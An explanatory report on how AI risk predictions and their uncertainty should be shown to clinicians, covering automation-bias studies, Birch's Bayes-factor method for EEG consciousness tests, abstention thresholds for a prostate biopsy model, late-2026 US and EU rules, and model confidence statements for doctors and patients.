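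A doctor is right to require stronger evidence to overrule a more confident prediction, provided the displayed risk is sound. But if the software displays 2% because it entered a zero for a missing MRI score, the same reasoning will lead the doctor to send home a man who may well have cancer. Clinicians can't correct this kind of error by looking more closely at the confidence figure, so developers have to find it beforehand by running stress tests and checking calibration in separate groups of patients.

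Clinicians may be more likely to follow wrong AI advice when they doubt their own judgement. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied the diagnosis of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Wrong AI advice led examiners to change their decisions incorrectly in 16.4% of cases, and they tended to be less confident in those cases. The AI's assessments were also often unstable in those cases, so displaying its uncertainty might have warned the examiners, but the study did not test this.

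### What clinicians want, what they trust and what helps them

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mostly wanted to know how to use a model's output and act on it in their daily work, while the experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance measures.

In *Is accuracy enough?*, a survey of health workers and patients in clinical neurophysiology, respondents often said that their trust in a model would depend on documented performance, representative training data and agreement with the clinician's judgment. Agreement with the clinician is a poor reason for trust, because a model is most useful when the clinician would otherwise have been wrong.

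Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten physicians who feared that they or their colleagues would default to the AI's decision in a busy hospital. Physicians in *It's still 100% on me* (2026) wanted to keep consulting colleagues about an AI's recommendation, even when they agreed with it.

The qualities clinicians ask for in a model can differ from those that make them trust it. Familiarity seemed to matter in the strep throat experiment. According to *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, clinicians gave a familiar scoring rule an average trust rating of 4.95, compared with 4.65 for an AI that displayed its performance. Greater agreement with the AI was also associated with lower trust in it.

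That last result conflicts with the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, which found that clinicians who trusted AI more were consistently more likely to accept its recommendations. The review's finding seems more reliable than one experiment, but the exception shows why researchers should measure reliance directly. The review also found that experienced clinicians, who usually perform better, trusted AI less than junior clinicians did. This seems reasonable for each group as a whole, but individual clinicians often could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

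Three physicians reviewed 315 cases in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) and trusted an AI more when they could see its intermediate steps and the results from its tools. They still sometimes relied on it when it was wrong, which is the error such displays are supposed to prevent. Three physicians are too few to show how common this would be among doctors in general, but the result is consistent with the trials of explanations, which often increased trust without reliably helping clinicians catch errors.

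The best evidence that confidence displays improve decisions comes from the experiments with lay people, and it applies to figures that vary from case to case and are usually right. Doctors would probably benefit from such figures too, since they are used to weighing uncertain test results. But they also have knowledge and habits that the lay participants lacked. The dermatologists' reluctance to accept correct advice suggests that a display might have to overcome under-reliance before it could help doctors much.

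### From written cases to real patients

Written cases are the easiest way to measure reliance, because researchers know the right answer, can decide when the AI will be wrong, and can study dangerous mistakes without harming anyone. But clinicians may behave differently with real patients, and there are reasons to expect both better and worse reliance in practice.

In the Pakistani trial, the researchers put errors into half of the recommendations for the second group. Errors are usually much rarer in practice. At the biopsy clinic, about one in 27 of the men below the 10% threshold has cancer, and the doctor may not find out about a missed cancer for years. A doctor who has seen dozens of low predictions without hearing of a mistake will probably check the next one less carefully. Time pressure could have the same effect. The sepsis physicians had no other patients waiting, and they took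 a median of 106 seconds per case.

Unlike a doctor reading a written case, a doctor with a real patient can examine them, repeat a test or ask a colleague. Fear of harming someone or being sued may also make doctors more careful, though not necessarily better at judging the model. A doctor who is afraid of missing a cancer might reject a low predicted risk even when it is right. Written cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often a clinic's own doctors will accept wrong predictions or reject right ones, but they can show whether one display is better than another under the same conditions.

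Even that comparison needs a large test. Nine mistakes in 30 opportunities to over-rely on the model give an over-reliance rate of 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 48%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20%, the clinic would need about 290 opportunities for each display. Only 30 of the 200 cases in the example provided one, so the clinic would need nearly 2,000 readings per display, and more if each doctor read many cases. It could reduce the number by choosing more cases where the model was wrong, but doctors might then become unusually suspicious of the model. The clinic would probably have to run the test with other hospitals.

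Such a test should randomly assign doctors to see the model's advice either alone or with its stated confidence. It should include cases where the model is confident but wrong, and report missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies separately. If showing the confidence reduces harm in the written cases, the hospitals can try it with real patients, asking doctors to record a decision before they see the model's prediction.

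## Writing the confidence statement for clinicians

The experiments on reliance give some support to showing figures that vary from patient to patient. But a doctor who sees only "19%" can't tell whether anyone has tested the model on men like her patient, or whether another radiologist's reading of the scan would have changed the result. A confidence statement is a short text, shown with the risk, that gives her this information. The developers and the hospital can write most of it in advance, and the software can fill in the details for each patient.

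### What to include, in order

1. The risk, as a number of patients out of 100
2. How uncertain that number is
3. Where the uncertainty comes from, and whether anything could reduce it
4. Whether the patient resembles the people on whom researchers tested the model
5. Known failures that could affect this patient
6. What the model leaves out

A frequency makes it clear that the risk describes a group and also gives the number of people without the disease. Riley and colleagues suggest wording that begins "In a group of 100 individuals with the same characteristics as you". If the figure comes from a calibration plot, the group should be 100 people with the same estimated risk, because their characteristics may differ. *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction* recommends adding a baseline for comparison and simple pictures for people who find numbers difficult. In the biopsy clinic, the baseline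 is 20 in 100.

To interpret a prediction's uncertainty, the doctor mainly needs to know whether the interval includes the decision threshold. Riley and colleagues also suggest calculating how much of the uncertainty distribution lies on each side of the threshold. If 60% lies below and 40% above, the doctor may want more information before deciding. If the interval is very wide, the doctor and patient may reasonably agree to ignore the model.

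The source of the uncertainty affects what the clinician should do next. When men with identical results have different outcomes, more training data won't help, but a new kind of test might. When the training data included few men like the patient, the model's prediction is less reliable and the clinician should rely more on other evidence. Sometimes the doubt is about one input, such as a borderline scan, and a second reading could settle it.

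Software can check some of the ways a patient resembles the test patients. It should check both individual values and combinations of values, since the test data may include men aged 48 and men with a PSA of 40 but nobody with both. It can't check anything that the records leave out, so the statement should also describe how doctors selected the test patients.

The statement should list only the known failures relevant to the patient, because doctors will soon stop reading a list that is the same on every screen. The last item is a reminder of what the doctor still has to find out. In the editorial *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma propose marking a "scope boundary" when a recommendation also depends on what the patient knows from experience. They warn that overly cautious output can also mislead when the evidence is very strong. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" is therefore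 a poor substitute for these six items.

### Facts about the model and confidence in one prediction

A figure that is correct for the whole model can be wrong for one patient. In the biopsy clinic, just under 4% of the men below the 10% threshold have cancer. That group can include a man with a risk of 9% and a man with a risk of 1%, so "4%" is too low for the first man and too high for the second. An AUROC is even less useful to a doctor assessing one patient.

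*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls information about a model's overall performance "documentation transparency" and information about each decision "inferential transparency". Doctors need both, because a risk estimate for one man is only as reliable as the tests behind it. The statement should distinguish the two with phrases such as "in tests on 1,000 men" and "for this man".

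### Degrees of evidence instead of a verdict

In *Medical AI, Inductive Risk, and the Communication of Uncertainty*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2023) worked out a way to do this for a much harder diagnosis. Some patients with brain injuries give no outward response to speech, yet their brain activity suggests that they are responding to commands. Researchers look for this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They ask the patient to open and close a hand, or to stop, and train a program to predict from the recording which command the patient heard. If its predictions are better than chance, they conclude that the patient is responding.

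The result may influence whether a family agrees to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Missing a response could lead to the death of someone who is conscious. Wrongly reporting one could give a family false hope, or make them fear that the patient is suffering.

In a 2019 study of 104 patients, Claassen and colleagues found responses in 16. They estimated that five of the 16 were probably due to chance, a false discovery rate (the share of positive results that are wrong) of 31%. Birch points out that five is the number to expect if none of the 104 patients was responding, so the true rate could be different. The correction is probably small, because even if a quarter of the patients were responding, chance would still produce about four false results among the rest.

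An earlier study reported responses in three of 16 patients, but critics who reanalysed the data with stricter methods found none. Birch thinks such choices of method reflect how much researchers fear each kind of error, and that families have no say in them. Telling a family the false discovery rate wouldn't solve this, because the evidence is much stronger for some patients than for others.

#### From a p-value to a probability

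Birch's first proposal is to report the strength of the evidence rather than "responding" or "not responding". The program's result comes with a p-value, the probability of guessing at least this well if the patient was not responding. A formula converts it into the Bayes factor bound, which is the most that the result could multiply the odds of a response:

Bayes factor bound = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

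The clinician also needs a prior, the probability of a response as estimated before the EEG. Birch wants clinicians to choose one for each patient. They would start from the highest realistic estimate of how common such responses are, then talk to the family and adjust the estimate slightly for the patient's injury and behaviour.

Suppose the p-value is 0.01 and the prior is 10%, roughly the rate in the 2019 study after subtracting the five doubtful cases. The bound is 1 / (2.718 × 0.01 × 4.605), or 8.0. The prior odds are 1 to 9, so the new odds are at most 8.0 × 1/9 = 0.89, and the probability is at most 0.89 / 1.89 = 47%.

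The probability would be at most 21% with a p-value of 0.05, the usual cutoff for a positive result, but could be as high as 86% with a p-value of 0.001. A yes-or-no report would describe all three patients as responding.

Finally, Birch recommends a standard scale of probability words. The British government has one with seven steps, from "remote chance" to "almost certain". Birch would change this scale because it reserves "realistic possibility" for probabilities of at least 40% and uses "likely" for anything from about 55% to 75%. The software would give both the words and the number. In Birch's example, the upper limit is 62%, so it is "at most moderately likely" that the patient responded. The report adds that this is the probability of a response to commands, not of consciousness, since a conscious patient may fail to respond for many reasons.

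#### The objection that the priors are contestable

The answer depends heavily on the prior. The table gives the highest probability of a response for three priors. The 25% figure comes from a 2024 study that found that up to a quarter of patients who seemed unaware could respond in this way.

| Prior | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 5% |
| 10% | 21% | 47% | 86% |
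| 25% | 45% | 73% | 95% |

A doctor who had already given up on a patient could enter a prior of 0.1%, and even very strong evidence would hardly matter. Birch calls such priors dogmatic and wants professional bodies to rule them out. But Wandrey, in *Patient values and inductive risk in disorders of consciousness*, doubts that they could agree on a range. Scientists disagree about which parts of the brain consciousness requires, so a prior that one clinician considers realistic may seem dogmatic to another.

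Wandrey also objects to letting the patient's attitude to the two errors influence the prior. Relatives would have to describe that attitude, and a systematic review found that they wrongly predict patients' treatment preferences in about a third of cases. They might also feel more guilt if their answers had changed the evidence as well as the decision. Wandrey would use a standard prior, adjusted only for clinical facts, and consider the patient's values when deciding how to respond to the result.

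Wandrey is right that values should be kept out of the probability. Raising a prior because a missed response would be terrible distorts the model's output, just as giving cancers extra weight does when training the biopsy model. Birch may not intend much of this, since he asks for clinical evidence to justify any change, but he also presents the family's involvement as a way of respecting the patient's values.

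Adopting a standard prior doesn't show whether 10% or 25% is the better estimate. The report could give the result for both, so a family would hear "at most 47% to 73%, depending on how common such responses are". It should also explain that the method is biased towards finding a response, because it combines the highest realistic prior with the greatest possible strength of evidence. This bias may grow with repeated testing. Birch suggests multiplying the bounds from several recordings, but a bound is never below 1, so a recording that suggests no response can't lower the product.

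For the biopsy model, the corresponding problem is the local cancer rate, which the clinic can measure and correct for by recalibrating the model. Birch's other proposals are easier to apply here, especially the proposal to give the number along with any words.

### When a model should abstain

Sometimes the best confidence statement is that the model has no answer. Abstaining matters most when software acts without a doctor, because nobody else will notice a doubtful case. According to LaRocco and colleagues, a 2021 article found that four widely cited medical models already in use had no way to abstain.

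The harms of each error determine when abstaining is worthwhile. Suppose the biopsy clinic one day lets software book biopsies and send men home by itself. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, sending home a man with risk p has an expected harm of 9p, and booking a biopsy has an expected harm of 1 − p. Let c be the expected harm of passing the case to a doctor, including the delay, the doctor's time and any mistakes the doctor would still make. The software should abstain when c is smaller than both of the other figures, which means when

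c/9 < p < 1 − c

If c is 0.5, the software should abstain for risks between 5.6% and 50%. If doctors are so busy that c is 0.8, it should abstain only between 8.9% and 20%. At 0.9 or above, abstaining is never worthwhile.

The range is lopsided because the two errors are not equally serious. With c at 0.5, the software needs a probability above 94% that a man has no cancer before sending him home, but only a 50% probability that he has it before booking a biopsy. A rule such as "abstain when confidence is below 90%" would treat the two errors alike. It would send home a man with a 9% risk and abstain on a man with an 80% risk, who plainly needs a biopsy.

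Passing a case to a doctor helps only if the doctor can add something, such as a second reading of the scan. A doctor who has the same five results and no time will do little better than the software, and c should reflect that.

The calculation also assumes that the displayed risk is reliable. The clinic therefore needs a separate rule that withholds the risk whenever a required field is blank or the patient is outside the group the model was tested on.

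#### What prescribers wanted

LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 US clinicians about software that prescribes drugs without a doctor reviewing each prescription. Utah is already running a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, and a bill in Congress would allow AI to qualify as a prescriber.

Of the respondents, 67.4% said they would not permit autonomous prescribing unless a mechanism halted the software and referred the case to a clinician when confidence was low. They would not necessarily permit it with this safeguard. Support for prescribing without a clinician's approval was highest for renewing low-risk drugs in uncomplicated patients, at only 23.5%.

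The clinicians also thought that calibration mattered. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated a calibrated referral mechanism as safer than software that never refers cases (3.71) and an uncalibrated one as less safe (2.06). This makes sense, because people may relax if they believe the software will refer its doubtful cases.

Their preferences depended on the source of the uncertainty.

| What the clinician should see | Several treatments are reasonable | The model has seen too few similar patients |
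|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence scores | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Clinical data but no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

LaRocco and colleagues favour withholding the recommendation when the model lacks data, because doctors might follow it anyway. The clinicians surveyed also leaned towards withholding it, but fewer than half chose that option. Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, so other clinicians may have different preferences. A survey of preferences also can't show which display leads to better prescribing. The sepsis physicians who saw a list of options did no better than those without advice.

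Only 5.3% of respondents wanted AI companies to be primarily responsible for setting the confidence cut-off, while 59.5% chose a regulator or another kind of board. The formula above supports their preference, because c depends on a hospital's staff and queues, and the harm ratio depends on its patients.

### What the rules required in late 2026

US requirements depend on whether the software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision support software for health professionals, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained the exemption in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, the software must let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation for themselves. According to a summary by the CITI Program, a training organisation, clinicians should see the data used, the validation, the limitations and any missing or unusual inputs.

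The FDA has also relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term it does not define, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *FDA cuts red tape on clinical decision support software* (2026). Software that predicts time-critical events still faces closer scrutiny. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, reports that the FDA's examples of tolerated software include some risk scores, such as one for cardiovascular events.

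A biopsy calculator that displays a risk might benefit from this policy, but software that displays only "biopsy" probably shouldn't benefit from it, because men with the same risk can reasonably choose differently.

For AI that does count as a device, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to *FDA releases draft guidance on submission recommendations for AI-enabled device software functions*, by the law firm King & Spalding, the labelling should include the model's inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations, and information that puts the output in context. The FDA also recommends a model card, a short summary of how developers built and tested the model. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finalising the draft was among the agency's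 top priorities for the next 12 months. The recommendations will not be binding even when final.

A separate US federal rule on decision-support transparency, issued in 2024, required companies that sell certified health records software to give users details of the predictive models they supply, including the intended use, training data and validation results. In December 2025 the government proposed dropping these requirements, so a hospital should check their current status before relying on them.

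The EU AI Act treats most medical AI that needs outside certification as high-risk. A high-risk system's instructions must state its purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output, overrule it and stay alert to automation bias. These duties did not yet bind medical device makers in late 2026. They were originally due to apply from August 2027, and the European Commission has proposed a later date.

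TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist for researchers who report prediction models, and it has no legal force of its own. Researchers following it should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and explain how users should handle missing or poor-quality inputs.

All of this is mainly about the model as a whole. LaRocco and colleagues observe that regulatory guidelines do not require calibrated confidence for each prediction, so a hospital that wants it will have to ask for it when buying the software.

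### Statements for the biopsy clinic

Suppose a 65-year-old man has a PSA of 5 ng/ml, a prostate of 60 ml, a normal rectal examination and an MRI score of 3, and the clinic's model gives him the same 19% risk as the Radtke calculator. A poor statement would be:

> Significant cancer unlikely. AI confidence: 81%. Validated on 1,000 patients.

The arithmetic is correct, but a doctor could easily send him home after reading it, although his risk is nearly twice the clinic's threshold. "Validated" also conceals which patients the clinic tested and what it found. A better statement, with an invented interval, would be:

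> Of 100 men with the same five results, about 19 would have clinically significant cancer and 81 would not. The clinic's average is 20 in 100. The 95% interval is 12 to 28, all above the clinic's 10% threshold, but it accounts only for the limited number of men in the training data. The MRI score could change the decision, because the estimate would fall to about 8 in 100 if a second radiologist scored the scan 2. This man resembles the men in our tests: his doctor selected him using MRI, no results are missing, and we have checked his radiologist's scoring. The model is known to miss more cancers when MRI scores are too low. When we lowered every score by one point, it missed 40 cancers per 1,000 men instead of 15. The model does not account for family history, other illnesses or the patient's wishes, and a low result is not grounds for cancelling a biopsy.

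A busy doctor may read only the first two paragraphs, so the software could keep the rest one click away. If the man did not resemble the patients used to test the model, a warning about this should come first.

The patient needs different wording from the doctor. The doctor can give the interval only to men who ask how sure the estimate is. Plain explanations may help. In *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, a randomised trial with surgical patients, a structured explanation reduced uncertainty about AI more than general supportive conversation did. The explanation acknowledged that the information might be uncertain and made clear that professionals were still responsible. Patients who feel less uncertain may still misunderstand a risk, so the clinic should ask men to explain the figure in their own words.

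The doctor might say:

> "I used a calculator to help me interpret your results, but I'm responsible for the advice I give you. Out of 100 men with results like yours, about 19 have a cancer that may need treatment, and 81 don't. I can't tell which group you're in. The estimate depends partly on how we read your scan, so I can ask a colleague to look at it again. A biopsy would tell us more. It can be painful, it occasionally causes an infection, and it may find a tumour that would never have harmed you. Without a biopsy, we could miss a cancer that would be easier to treat now. Which of those worries you more?"
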